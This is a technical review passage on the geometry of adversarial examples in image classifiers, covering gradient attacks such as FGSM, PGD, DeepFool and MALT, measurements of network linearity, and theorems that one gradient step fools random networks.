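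Goodfellow and colleagues had been less successful with an L1 penalty on the first layer of a maxout network. A coefficient of 0.0025 left the network with more than 5% error on its training digits, and smaller coefficients gave no benefit. Tanay and Griffin also report that weight decay helped less in more nonlinear models.

The case for overfitting as an explanation is therefore much weaker for large image networks than for SVMs. Weight decay in a deep network acts mostly on features that don't correspond to pixel distances, which may be why it has little effect, but Tanay and Griffin haven't shown that a better regulariser would work. A rival explanation is that the fragile directions carry real information about new images, in which case removing them would reduce accuracy.

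Boundary tilting keeps much of the linear explanation. A flat boundary is enough to produce adversarial examples, without scattered pockets of errors. The attack still follows the gradient, many small changes add up along it, and random noise rarely points that way. Tanay and Griffin reject the idea that the number of inputs matters in itself, and instead explain adversarial examples by the direction of the weights relative to the data. The number of inputs can still matter indirectly, because larger images tend to have more directions along which the data hardly vary.

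For a deep network, the 2018 paper estimates the distance to the boundary by dividing the score by the L2 norm of its gradient. This estimate is reliable only if the score stays close to its linear approximation at the image all the way to the boundary.

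## How straight trained networks are along the attack direction

Only measurement can show how well a deep network's gradient predicts its scores beyond the linear region around an image. Goodfellow and colleagues measured this for a handwritten 4 by plotting a maxout network's ten scores against ε as the image moved forwards and backwards along its FGSM direction.

The scores of any maxout network are piecewise linear along a line, so the plot was bound to have straight stretches, but their length was a new finding. The network labelled the image correctly only in a narrow range around ε = 0. Outside that range, each wrong label persisted over a wide interval of ε, and the scores grew more extreme until the image no longer looked like a digit.

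### Why wide intervals count against pockets

In the trace, almost any sufficiently large ε caused an error. This counts against a guess by Szegedy and colleagues that adversarial examples might be scattered like the rational numbers, close to every image but each in a tiny region. If they were, the label should change repeatedly as ε grows, and an attacker would need exactly the right ε to cause an error.

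If the class scores are straight lines along the attack direction, any two cross at most once, so once a rival class overtakes the correct one, its lead keeps growing until one of the scores bends. Under the linear explanation, a perturbation also needs only enough length and a positive dot product with the gradient of the loss, so it doesn't have to follow the gradient exactly. Half of all directions have a positive dot product with the gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that the direction of a perturbation matters more than the exact point it reaches.

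However, a line with a wide interval of errors could run along a thin sheet of them, so the interval doesn't show that the region is wide in 784 dimensions. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) searched many directions around each of 100 CIFAR-10 images. They found the nearest point on the decision boundary, then the nearest one in a direction at right angles to the first, and so on for up to 50 directions. They then drew 100 random directions from the subspace these spanned and located the boundary along each by binary search.

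The boundary stayed close as Paiton and colleagues added dimensions. Its average distance grew slowly and smoothly, mostly over the first few. For a normally trained network, the perturbations were still hard to see at the 50th direction. They argue that this rules out isolated pockets, and it's much stronger evidence than a single trace.

The averages may be somewhat too low because they exclude directions that left the valid pixel range before reaching a boundary. These could be as many as 60% of the directions sampled for the normally trained network. Fifty dimensions are a small part of CIFAR-10's 3,072, so the result is compatible with random noise failing as an attack.

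### Counting the linear regions on a line

A plotted trace can miss small bends between the values of ε that the experimenter happened to try. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, found a way to compute every bend exactly. For a ReLU network and a line between two inputs, their algorithm works as follows:

1. Compute the first layer's weighted sums at both ends of the line. A weighted sum changes at a constant rate along a line, so the two ends determine everything in between.
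2. Find the ReLUs whose input changes sign. If the input is $a$ at one end and $b$ at the other, the unit switches at a fraction $a/(a-b)$ of the way along.
3. Cut the line at all these points. No unit switches within a piece, so the layer is affine on each.
4. Treat every piece as a new line and repeat the procedure for the next layer.

Their example is a toy network that takes a person's age and income and returns a loan score and a premium. The line runs from a 20-year-old earning $30,000 to a 30-year-old earning $50,000. The input of the first ReLU rises from −1 to 2, so it becomes active one third of the way along. The input of the second falls from 4 to −2, so it becomes inactive two thirds of the way along. The line therefore crosses three linear regions, with borders at ages 23.3 and 26.7.

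With $l$ layers of $d$ ReLUs each, the number of linear pieces along the line grows at most like $d^l$, far below the exponential number possible in the whole input space. In practice most ReLUs never switch along the line, and computing the pieces often took seconds for networks with more than 60,000 units.

Sotoudeh and Thakur applied the algorithm to the line from a test image to its FGSM version, using attacks that changed the label. They divided the number of regions the line crossed by its length, and did the same for a random perturbation of equal size. For one CIFAR-10 image of a bird that the network relabelled as a cat, there were 213 regions per unit of length towards the adversarial example and 129 in the random direction.

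The table gives the density along the FGSM line divided by the density along the random line. Each entry shows the median across images, followed by the range of the middle half in brackets.

| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.36 (0.99–1.76) | 1.78 (1.60–2.02) |
| PGD adversarial training | 1.22 (0.97–1.51) | 1.84 (1.65–2.10) |
| DiffAI | 0.98 (0.92–1.38) | 1.67 (1.47–2.03) |

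DiffAI trains a network to keep a provable bound on its worst-case loss low. On CIFAR-10, attack lines clearly crossed more regions than random lines. The difference was less consistent on MNIST, where attack lines crossed fewer regions than random lines for about a quarter of the images in the normally trained network.

### Does this refute the linear explanation?

Sotoudeh and Thakur say that their results falsify the fundamental assumption of the linear explanation, which they take to be that an image and its adversarial version share a linear region. The two clearly don't. But Goodfellow and colleagues had already published a trace with bends in it, and their argument doesn't need a single region. For any ReLU network, the change in a score along the perturbation $\eta$ is

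$$S(x+\eta)-S(x)=\eta^\top\bar g,$$

where $\bar g$ is the average gradient along the line. The attack works if the average slope is steep enough, however many bends there are.

The number of bends is a poor guide to the average slope. Suppose a line crosses 200 borders and its slope changes at each by 0.5% of the initial value. If each change is randomly up or down, the final slope typically differs from the initial one by 7%. If all the changes go the same way, the slope either doubles or falls to zero.

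Another experiment in the same paper suggests that most borders matter little. Sotoudeh and Thakur also computed average gradients along the line from a black image to a CIFAR-10 photograph. In the smallest of three networks, this line crossed 2,583 regions on average, yet 92 evenly spaced gradients were usually enough to get the average to within 5%. In the largest, 223 gradients were enough for 14,065 regions. (These figures exclude images that needed more than 1,000.)

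Sotoudeh and Thakur acknowledge that the linearity explanation doesn't require the original image and the adversarial example to lie in a single linear region, so they ran a second test. They compared the gradient at the original image with the gradient in each region on the line to the adversarial example, weighting each region by its length on the line. The average error was over 250%, which is too large to come from kinks that leave the network nearly linear. If this error is the length of the difference between the gradients divided by the length of the original gradient, then the gradients along the line were on average at least 1.5 times as long as the one FGSM used.

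Even so, one step can still work. Suppose the gradient keeps its original component and gains a second one, 2.5 times as long, at right angles to both the original gradient and the perturbation. The error is then 250%, but the slope along the FGSM line hasn't changed, so the loss rises exactly as it would under the linear approximation. The direction of steepest ascent, however, is now 68° away from the original gradient. An attacker who recomputed the gradient at this point would find a much better direction than the one FGSM is following.

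The 250% figure therefore shows that these networks don't stay close to their tangent throughout a neighbourhood, but they could still stay close to it along the attack direction. Testing that weaker claim would require comparing the average slope along that direction with the slope at the image.

The line to the FGSM image usually crossed fewer regions in robustly trained networks. On CIFAR-10, the normally trained network had a median of 3.4 times as many regions per unit length along this line as the DiffAI network, and at least 4.9 times as many for a quarter of the images. PGD training had a smaller effect. The median ratio was 1.5 on CIFAR-10 but 0.88 on MNIST, where the PGD-trained network had slightly more regions than the normal one. Sotoudeh and Thakur leave open whether fewer regions make a network more robust, robustness leads to fewer regions, or a third factor causes both.

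### Attacks that recompute the gradient

If the gradient changes along the way, an attacker can gain by computing it more than once. Kurakin and colleagues proposed the simplest version, the basic iterative method, which applies FGSM repeatedly with a small step size α:

$$x_{k+1}=\mathrm{clip}\big(x_k+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_k,y))\big)$$

The clipping keeps every pixel within ε of its original value and within the valid range. They set α to one grey level and used slightly more steps than it takes to move a pixel by ε, for example 10 steps when ε is 8 levels and 20 when it is 16.

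Projected gradient descent (PGD), as used in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), takes the same kind of step but starts from a random point within the budget. "Projection" means moving to the nearest permitted image after each step, which for an L∞ budget is the same as clipping. The attacker can restart from several random points and keep the result with the highest loss.

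A network with two pixels is enough to show what the extra steps gain. Let $u$ and $v$ be the changes to the pixels, each at most 0.1 in size, and suppose the correct class leads its only rival by

$$L(u,v)=0.1-u+0.1v-5uv$$

At the original image, the lead's slope is −1 in $u$ and 0.1 in $v$, so FGSM raises $u$ by 0.1 and lowers $v$ by 0.1. The tangent predicts a lead of −0.01, which would mean the attack succeeds. But the last term adds 0.05, so the true lead is 0.04 and the attack fails.

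The same term reverses the effect of $v$ once $u$ is above 0.02. From then on, the attacker should raise $v$ instead of lowering it. With steps of 0.025, a multi-step attack corrects the mistake after its first step:

| Step | $u$ | $v$ | Lead of the correct class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.025 | −0.025 | 0.076 |
| 2 | 0.050 | 0 | 0.050 |
| 3 | 0.075 | 0.025 | 0.018 |
| 4 | 0.100 | 0.050 | −0.020 |

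DeepFool also recomputes the gradient, but it looks for the smallest change and has no budget. In each round it does the following:

1. Replace every score by its tangent at the current image. The boundaries between classes are then flat.
2. Work out the distance to each rival's boundary, which is the gap between the two scores divided by the length of the difference between their gradients.
3. Jump straight to the nearest of these boundaries.
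4. Stop if the label has changed. Otherwise, start another round from the new image.

At the end, DeepFool lengthens the total perturbation by 2% so that it lands just across the boundary. On an affine classifier, the first jump is exact. In the two-pixel example, the first jump closes 95% of the gap and the second closes the rest. The total perturbation is 0.104 long, about 10% longer than the shortest one that changes the label, because the first jump was slightly off in direction and DeepFool never goes back to shorten its path.

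*DeepFool* reports that its method usually needed fewer than three iterations on real networks. This is good evidence that the networks are nearly linear, but only over very short distances. For the two ImageNet networks in the paper, the average perturbation was between 0.2% and 0.3% of the length of the image vector. The corresponding FGSM perturbations were 13 to 25 times as long, so the linear approximation has to hold over a proportionally greater distance.

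### One step against many on the same network

The table shows each undefended network's accuracy under one-step and many-step attacks. The CIFAR-10 results are from Mądry and colleagues, who tested a simple and a wider version of a network. The Inception v3 results are from *Binary Iterative Method for Non-targeted Adversarial Attack* (2026), which used 1,000 ImageNet images and the basic iterative method.

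| Network | No attack | FGSM | FGSM from a random start | 7 steps | Full multi-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, simple | 92.7% | 27.5% | 19.6% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 95.2% | 32.7% | 25.1% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Inception v3 | – | 35.6% | – | – | 2.5% |

For the simple CIFAR-10 network, FGSM changed the label of about 70% of the images that the network had classified correctly. Taking 20 steps within the same budget changed 99%, and seven steps did nearly as well. So the linear approximation at the original image was good enough to find an adversarial example for most images, but for more than a quarter of them, FGSM missed one that was within the budget. Even moving to a random point before taking the single step helped, so the gradient at the original image wasn't the best one available nearby.

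A multi-step attack can succeed where FGSM fails even if every class score is exactly linear. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss weights each rival class by its probability, and these weights shift as the attack moves the input. FGSM may divide its single step among several rivals, while a multi-step attack can concentrate on whichever rival's score is nearing the true class's. Extra steps gain nothing only when there are two classes and the scores are linear. The accuracy gap between the two attacks therefore gives at most an upper limit on how many of FGSM's failures are due to curvature in the scores.

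Some other findings are harder to explain without curvature. Mądry and colleagues found adversarial perturbations that had a negative dot product with the gradient at the original image. If the loss were linear, these perturbations would have lowered it. They also found that successful perturbations matched the gradient less closely as the budget increased, as expected if the linear approximation becomes less accurate with distance.

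In another experiment, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The final losses were nearly the same, but the final images were far apart, and the directions to them were almost at right angles. If the loss rose steadily in a fixed direction, every run would have ended at the same corner of the permitted box. The maxima don't seem to be isolated, though, because on the straight line between two of them, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point.

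Kurakin and colleagues' results on Inception v3 help explain the plateau described earlier, where raising FGSM's budget from 2 to 32 grey levels did little further damage. The basic iterative method did better than FGSM at every budget below 48 levels, so adversarial examples existed for many of the images that FGSM failed on. A longer step in the original direction did not reach them. Above 48 levels, the iterative method no longer had an advantage.

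*DeepFool* mentions a more extreme case in a footnote. On some datasets, FGSM couldn't get every image misclassified even with a very large ε. This would be impossible if the scores were linear and the images weren't clipped. An FGSM step raises the probability-weighted average of the scores relative to the correct class's score, so at least one other class's score must rise relative to the correct class's. If the scores were linear, that score would eventually become the higher of the two as ε grew. For the images that were never misclassified, the relative rise must therefore have slowed or reversed at some distance from the image, unless clipping limited the perturbation or the computed gradient had rounded to zero.

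The same paper's comparison of perturbation sizes is weaker evidence than it looks. To remove the difference in norms, the researchers ran an L∞ version of DeepFool and found that FGSM's perturbations were still larger:

| Network | DeepFool | FGSM | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.10 | 0.26 | 2.6 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.04 | 0.11 | 2.8 |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.008 | 0.024 | 3.0 |
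| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 0.028 | 1.9 |

But the DeepFool figure is the average of the smallest change that fools the network on each image, whereas the FGSM figure is a single perturbation size large enough to fool it on 90% of images. The FGSM figure would usually be larger even for a perfectly linear classifier. If the distances to the boundary followed an exponential distribution, for example, it would be 2.3 times as large. Most of the ratios in the table could therefore come from how the two sizes were defined, with little or no curvature.

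### Following the attack step by step

Recording every step of an attack shows when the label changes, which accuracy after the last step doesn't. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, did this for a 20-step PGD attack on 3,000 clothing images from Fashion-MNIST, which has the same format as MNIST. The target was a small convolutional network with 91.6% accuracy on ordinary images. In a full evaluation with three restarts, it misclassified all 10,000 test images at budgets of both 0.1 and 0.2.

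In most of the recorded attacks with a budget of 0.1, the network misclassified the image right after the first of 20 gradient steps, and the other 19 only made the error worse. The first step was only a quarter of the budget, or about six grey levels, but it followed a random start that had already moved each pixel by up to the full budget.

Durgule also measured the angle between successive gradients. In the undefended network, the gradients were moderately aligned at first and became less aligned as the attack went on. This is consistent with the tangent being useful near the input and misleading further away. Some of the decline may have another cause, because the loss levelled off before the attack ended, and near a maximum even small steps can overshoot and make the gradient turn sharply.

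A network with well-aligned gradients isn't necessarily robust. The same study compared two adversarially trained networks, and the one with much better aligned gradients at the first step was far less accurate under attack at the larger budget.

### MALT: choosing a target from the tangent

A multi-step attack can't easily correct a badly chosen target class. AutoAttack, the standard set of thorough attacks, includes attacks on chosen targets, but it tries only the nine rivals with the highest scores, since trying all 999 on ImageNet would take too long. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, choose the nine differently. Their method, MALT (Mesoscopic Almost Linearity Targeting), ranks each candidate class $j$ by

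$$\frac{S_y(x)-S_j(x)}{\|\nabla S_y(x)-\nabla S_j(x)\|_2}$$

where $y$ is the class the network currently assigns. The numerator is the gap the attacker has to close, and the denominator is how fast a step of length 1 can close it. The class with the smallest ratio comes first.

This is DeepFool's rule for finding the nearest boundary, but MALT applies it only once, at the original image. In the one-input example from the section on FGSM, class B trailed by 1 and could gain 1 per unit, while class C trailed by 3 and could gain 5. The ratios of gap to gain are 1 for B and 0.6 for C, so MALT would choose C, the only class the attacker could reach within the budget.

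The rule is exact for linear scores and an L2 limit. For a deep network, it assumes that the gradients at the original image still rank the classes correctly at the distance of an adversarial example. Melamed and colleagues take this assumption from proofs about random networks, which can be highly nonlinear over long distances but almost linear over the intermediate distances that matter for attacks.

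MALT computes the ratio for the 100 highest-scoring classes and attacks the best nine. Each attack runs 100 steps of a PGD variant that adjusts its step size automatically. Melamed and colleagues tested MALT on nine robustly trained networks for CIFAR-100 (which is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes) and ImageNet. It succeeded on every image where AutoAttack did, and on a few more. The most robust ImageNet network kept 59.90% accuracy under AutoAttack and 59.84% under MALT, a difference of about three images in 5,000. In two of the cases where only MALT succeeded, the target classes that worked ranked only 18th and 52nd by score.

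MALT was also about five times faster than AutoAttack on ImageNet and 3.5 times faster on CIFAR-100. Most of this speedup is unrelated to linearity. In the worst case, AutoAttack runs the network forwards or backwards 9,727 times per image and MALT does so 1,900 times, but 5,000 of AutoAttack's runs come from a gradient-free attack that MALT leaves out.

The better evidence for near-linearity is that successful attacks were concentrated on MALT's first-ranked targets much more than on the classes with the highest scores. But ranking classes is easier than predicting their scores. The tangent approximation can be wrong by a large factor and still put the right class among the first nine, and MALT relies on 100 further gradients to reach that class.

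Melamed and colleagues also measured the nonlinearity directly. They moved each image towards the edge of the budget in 100 equal steps, once in a random direction and once along the gradient, and recorded how much the gradient had changed relative to its original length. The budget was 8/255 on CIFAR-100 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

The gradient hardly changed in random directions. Along the gradient, each small part of the step changed the gradient very little, but the changes accumulated. The total change was nearly the same on both datasets, although ImageNet images have 49 times as many input values. The budgets and networks also differed, so this is only weak evidence about the effect of dimension.

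When Melamed and colleagues plotted the network's scores along the path to an adversarial example, the curves stayed close to their tangent lines. The curves looked less straight for one image on which AutoAttack had failed. The researchers conjecture that this is because adversarial examples for that image are hard to find, and infer that the network is less linear in the directions that lead to them.

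None of these measurements used an undefended network, and Melamed and colleagues say the success of multi-step attacks shows that standard classifiers are not entirely linear at this distance. The gradient changed by over 250% in Sotoudeh and Thakur's test, but that test used different networks, attacks and images, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to robust training.

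Paiton and colleagues made the comparison on matching networks, but measured the curvature of the decision boundary instead of the curvature of the scores. At each of 50 boundary points near correctly classified images, they computed how strongly the boundary curves in every direction. The boundaries of normally trained networks were clearly curved, and more so within the subspaces of nearby errors than within random subspaces. Adversarial training made the boundaries much flatter. The training method affected curvature more than the network's design or its accuracy on ordinary images did.

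A curved boundary means that the difference between two scores is nonlinear, but that difference can still change linearly along a particular path to the boundary. In the two-pixel example, the lead is $0.1-u$ as long as $v$ stays at zero, so an attacker who changes only $u$ would see a linear network and reach the boundary at a distance of 0.1. Because the boundary curves, there is a closer error at a distance of 0.094, where $v$ is not zero.

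## Proofs that one gradient step fools random networks

Measurements show how close to linear a network is only at the images and along the directions tested, but more can be proved about networks with random weights. Since 2020, several theorems have shown that a tiny change to an input flips the output of almost every such network, and most of the proofs work by showing that the network is nearly linear. Networks have random weights before training starts, so the theorems describe untrained networks.

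### The setting

The simplest network in these papers has $k$ hidden units and one output:

$$f(x)=\frac1{\sqrt k}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}a_\ell\,\psi(w_\ell\cdot x)$$

The sign of $f$ is the label, and $\psi$ is the activation function, for example a ReLU. Each weight vector $w_\ell$ has $d$ normally distributed entries with variance $1/d$, so its length is about 1. Each $a_\ell$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The input $x$ is fixed before the weights are drawn and has length $\sqrt d$, the length of a vector whose entries have a typical size of 1. The question is whether a change to $x$ of length about 1 flips the sign of $f$.

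A random linear function suggests that one gradient step should fool a random network. If $f(x)=w\cdot x$, the output is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the gradient is $w$, which has length 1. The distance from the input to the decision boundary is therefore $|f(x)|$, which is less than 1 for 68% of draws and less than 2.6 for 99%. A change of length 1 is 1.8% of the input's length for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, and 0.26% for a photograph with 150,528 values.

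### Four papers, from shrinking layers to any width

Daniely and Schacham (2020) gave the first proof for deep networks in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*. They considered ReLU networks in which every layer is much narrower than the one before. In most such networks, an attacker who follows the gradient in very small steps flips the sign of the output after a path of length about 1, up to a logarithmic factor.

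Their proof tracks only the length of the gradient. Inactive ReLUs delete columns from the weight matrices, but each matrix reduces the dimension so much that the remaining columns still span the next layer. The gradient therefore can't become short anywhere near the input, and the output keeps falling along the path. The proof allows the gradient to change direction, so it doesn't require the network to be nearly linear, and it doesn't show that a single step would work.

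*A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) proved that one gradient step is enough to fool random two-layer networks. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended the result to any fixed number of layers. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) removed the upper limit on width and most restrictions on the activation function.

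| Theorem | Layers | Activation | Width | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | fixed number | ReLU | each layer much narrower than the last | many small steps |
| Bubeck and colleagues | two | smooth | less than exponential in $d$ | one step |
| Bubeck and colleagues | two | ReLU | above about $d\log^2 d$, below about $e^{d^{0.24}}$ | one step |
| Bartlett and colleagues | fixed number | ReLU | narrowest layer above a power of the logarithm of the widest | one step |
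| Montanari and Wu | two or more | almost any continuous function | any width that grows with $d$ | one step |

Results of this kind must limit the network's depth. Bartlett and colleagues also prove that random ReLU networks can compute an almost constant function if their depth grows like a power of $d$. Such a network has no adversarial examples because it gives nearly every input the same label.

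### Why one step is enough

For a smooth activation, the argument of Bubeck and colleagues needs the sizes of three quantities: the output, the gradient and the curvature.

Squaring the output gives a sum over pairs of hidden units. The signs $a_\ell$ are independent, so the terms for two different units average to zero. This leaves the average of $\psi(Z)^2$ for a standard normal $Z$, which is a constant. The output therefore has a typical size of about 1, however many inputs or hidden units the network has.

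The gradient is

$$\nabla f(x)=\frac1{\sqrt k}\sum_\ell a_\ell\,\psi'(w_\ell\cdot x)\,w_\ell$$

The gradient adds up $k$ vectors of length about 1, each with a random sign and scaled by the slope of its unit. The sum has length about $\sqrt k$, which the factor in front cancels, so the gradient's length is also about 1.

The curvature along a direction $u$ of length 1 is

$$\frac1{\sqrt k}\sum_\ell a_\ell\,\psi''(w_\ell\cdot x)\,(w_\ell\cdot u)^2$$

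Each $w_\ell\cdot u$ has size about $1/\sqrt d$, so its square is about $1/d$. The signs are again random, so the curvature in a typical direction is also about $1/d$. But the proof depends on the largest curvature over all directions. Covering all directions with a fine grid takes a number of points exponential in $d$, and the largest of that many normal draws is about $\sqrt d$ standard deviations from zero. The largest curvature is therefore about $\sqrt d/d=1/\sqrt d$.

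The curvature is small enough that, within a distance $R$ of the input, the gradient changes by at most about $R/\sqrt d$. Since the gradient has length 1, this change is relatively small as long as $R$ is much smaller than $\sqrt d$. In that range the function is nearly linear, and the error of the linear approximation for a gradient step is at most the predicted change in the function times the relative change in the gradient.

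If the output is 1, the gradient has length 1 and the attacker takes a step of length 2 against the gradient, the linear approximation predicts an output of −1.

| | $d=3{,}072$ | $d=150{,}528$ |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the input | 55 | 388 |
| Step as a share of that length | 3.6% | 0.52% |
| Largest curvature, about $1/\sqrt d$ | 0.018 | 0.0026 |
| Largest change in the gradient | 0.036 | 0.005 |
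| Output after the step | −1 ± 0.07 | −1 ± 0.01 |

Bubeck and colleagues present their theorems as theoretically confirming Goodfellow and colleagues' hypothesis. This is fair for random networks, because they first prove that the networks are nearly linear and then derive the attack from that.

The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, which are large at these sizes. With the smooth activation tanh, a million hidden units and a 1% chance of failure, the proof's bound on how much the gradient changes over a distance of 1 is 1.26 at $d=3{,}072$, but the gradient's length is only about 0.68. The proof therefore gives no guarantee for an input the size of a CIFAR-10 image. At $d=150{,}528$, the bound is 0.24, about a third of the gradient's length.

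Experiments suggest that the effect appears at much smaller sizes. Bubeck and colleagues drew 100 random networks for each setting and tried 100 inputs on each. In networks with one hidden layer, a gradient step flipped the output's sign every time when the input dimension $d$ and the number of hidden units were both above 50. They allowed steps of up to 20 times the gradient, which can be longer than the input when $d$ is only 50. But the average multiple needed stayed about the same as $d$ grew, so the change shrank relative to the input. Networks with up to six hidden layers behaved the same way but needed a higher input dimension and more hidden units to reach 100%.

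### Three scales, and why ReLUs need the smallest

Bubeck and colleagues describe how the function behaves around an input at different scales. At the *macroscopic* scale, changes to the input are about as long as the input itself, $\sqrt d$, and the function may be very complicated. At the *mesoscopic* scale, changes are much shorter than $\sqrt d$, and the function is nearly linear. The step that flips the output's sign is about 1 long, so it belongs to this scale. ReLU networks require a third, *microscopic* scale, for changes much shorter than 1.

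A ReLU network's gradient jumps whenever a hidden unit switches on or off. The proof for smooth activations checks the gradient on a grid of points and relies on smoothness to cover the gaps between them. This argument fails for ReLUs because a unit can switch on or off between two grid points, however close they are.

Bubeck and colleagues count the switches instead. With high probability, at most $4d$ hidden units switch within any one gap, and together they change the gradient by at most about $\sqrt{d/k}$, up to a logarithmic factor. This is small only if the network has many more hidden units than inputs, which is why the ReLU theorem requires a minimum width.

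At the mesoscopic scale, many units switch, but they are a small share of the total. For a change of length 1 at right angles to the input, a given unit switches with probability $1/(\pi\sqrt d)$. In a network with 10,000 hidden units, that is about 57 units at $d=3{,}072$ and 8 at $d=150{,}528$. Each switch marks a crossing into another linear region. One small step can cross dozens of these regions while a random network stays close to its tangent, which supports the view that Sotoudeh and Thakur's region counts don't refute the linear explanation.

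The ReLU theorems apply only to extremely large networks. The constants in the two-layer theorem are unspecified, but if they are all 1 and we allow the theorem to fail for 37% of networks, no width meets its conditions at $d=3{,}072$ or $d=150{,}528$. It would require at least 198,000 hidden units and at most 83 in the first case, and at least 21 million and at most 40,000 in the second.

Bartlett and colleagues' proof has a similar problem, since it requires the narrowest layer to have at least $(C\ell\log d_{\max})^{240\ell}$ units, where $\ell$ is the number of hidden layers, $d_{\max}$ is the largest width and $C$ is a constant. With $C=1$, one hidden layer and a largest width of 3,072, the minimum is about $10^{217}$ units. These limits probably come from the method of proof, because the same behaviour appeared in experiments on networks with a few hundred units or fewer.

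### Near-linearity along the gradient only

Whether a one-step attack succeeds depends only on the network's output at two points, the input and the end of the step. Montanari and Wu therefore prove linearity only along the gradient direction, which is weaker than linearity throughout the neighbourhood.

The difficulty is that the gradient depends on the same random weights as the function, so the attacker's direction isn't independent of the network. Montanari and Wu deal with this by separating what the attacker has used from what remains random. Computing the output and gradient slopes at $x$ uses each weight vector only through the single number $w_\ell\cdot x$. The part of $w_\ell$ at right angles to $x$ is still normally distributed and independent of those numbers. The gradient can then be written exactly as

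$$\nabla f(x)=\alpha_\parallel\,x+\alpha_\perp\,z_\perp$$

where $z_\perp$ is a fresh random vector at right angles to $x$. The first term has a length of only about $1/\sqrt d$, while the second has a length of about 1. So the gradient points almost at random, nearly perpendicular to the input.

They apply the same reasoning at the end of the step. They fix the few combinations of weights that matter there, treat the rest as fresh random draws, and work out the joint distribution of the two outputs. This avoids having to control exponentially many directions at once, so the upper limit on width disappears. The earlier limits had left open whether exponentially wide networks might be more robust. The result also covers infinitely wide networks, which behave as Gaussian processes (random functions whose values at any set of points are jointly normal).

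Because the theorem is so general, the step length may have to grow with $d$, although it can grow arbitrarily slowly. For the most general activations, the theorem also gives no rate at which the success probability approaches 1. A separate theorem gives explicit probabilities when the activation's slope is bounded.

This result makes the attack's success weaker evidence for the linear explanation. Where the conditions of Bubeck and colleagues or Bartlett and colleagues hold, a random network is close to its linear approximation throughout a neighbourhood of the input. Outside those conditions, Montanari and Wu prove that the attack succeeds, but they do not show that the network is nearly linear throughout the neighbourhood. Even in a random network, then, the success of one gradient step is evidence only about how the network behaves in the direction of that step.

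### Convolutional networks

Daniely and Schacham conjectured that convolutional networks have the same weakness. Convolutional networks are harder to analyse because they use the same weights at every position in an image, so the entries of the full weight matrix aren't independent.

*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (Daniely, 2025) gives a proof that doesn't use linearity. An input to such a network has $d$ channels at each position, and one can apply the same rotation to the channel vector at every position. The output of a random first layer has the same distribution for the original and the rotated input. If the activations are odd, meaning that $\psi(-a)=-\psi(a)$, then negating the input flips the sign of the network's output, so at least half of all rotations give an output of zero or more, and at least half give zero or less.

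In high dimensions, if a set contains half of all rotations, almost every other rotation is very close to one in the set. Nearly every rotated input therefore has a neighbour with the opposite label. Because rotation doesn't change the distribution of the first layer's weights, the original input also has such a neighbour for most draws of the weights. The argument extends to ReLU networks with a fixed number of layers.

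The proof shows that random networks can have adversarial examples for reasons unrelated to linearity. But it doesn't show how to find them, so near-linearity remains the better explanation of why a gradient step works. The distance in the theorem is also about $1/\sqrt d$ of the input's length, where $d$ is the number of channels. A colour photograph has only three channels, so the bound is useless for ordinary images.

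Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, brought back the gradient step. With probability at least 0.95, a single step whose length doesn't grow with the image flips the sign. They first simplify the argument to a continuous path. If the output is at most $a$, the gradient has length at least $C$, and the gradient changes by at most $C/3$ within a distance of $2a/C$, then following it for that distance lowers the output by at least

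$$\frac{2a}{C}\cdot\frac{2C}{3}=\frac{4a}{3}$$

which is more than enough to change its sign. To control the gradient, they split each convolution into separate frequencies, much as a sound splits into tones. Each frequency involves only a small random matrix, and standard results limit how far such a matrix can stretch a vector.

This proof requires smooth activations, a fixed depth and layers that don't widen much. Daniely and Mehalel only conjecture the result for ReLUs. Each layer, starting with the input, must also have more channels than a constant times the logarithm of its number of positions. For a 224 × 224 photograph that logarithm is 10.8, so three colour channels are enough only if the unspecified constant is below about 0.28.

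### L2 steps, arbitrary inputs and untrained weights

All these theorems measure input changes in L2, while FGSM uses L∞. For the nearly linear networks of Bubeck and colleagues, the difference is small. The entries of a random gradient are roughly normal, so its L1 norm is about $0.8\sqrt d$ times its L2 norm. FGSM must therefore change each coordinate by about $1.25/\sqrt d$ to change the output as much as a gradient step of L2 length 1. The FGSM step then has L2 length of about 1.25, well inside the mesoscopic scale.

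If pixel values originally had a standard deviation of 64 grey levels, this budget is 1.4 levels at $d=3{,}072$ and 0.2 at $d=150{,}528$. Montanari and Wu's proof is harder to extend to FGSM, because it establishes near-linearity along the gradient and FGSM moves in a different direction.

The theorems hold for any fixed input of the right length, whether it is a photograph or pure noise. Daniely and Schacham regard this as a strength because it locates the cause in the network. Unlike the limits that Shafahi and colleagues derived from the data, the theorems apply even where a robust classifier exists, as one presumably does for tasks that people perform reliably. But because they treat all these inputs alike, they can't explain why some kinds of image are easier to attack than others.

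The largest gap in these theorems is that they don't cover trained networks. An untrained network's label means nothing, and its output is small only because its weights are unaligned with the input. Training must create some alignment, and the theorems don't determine how much.

### Networks trained near their starting point

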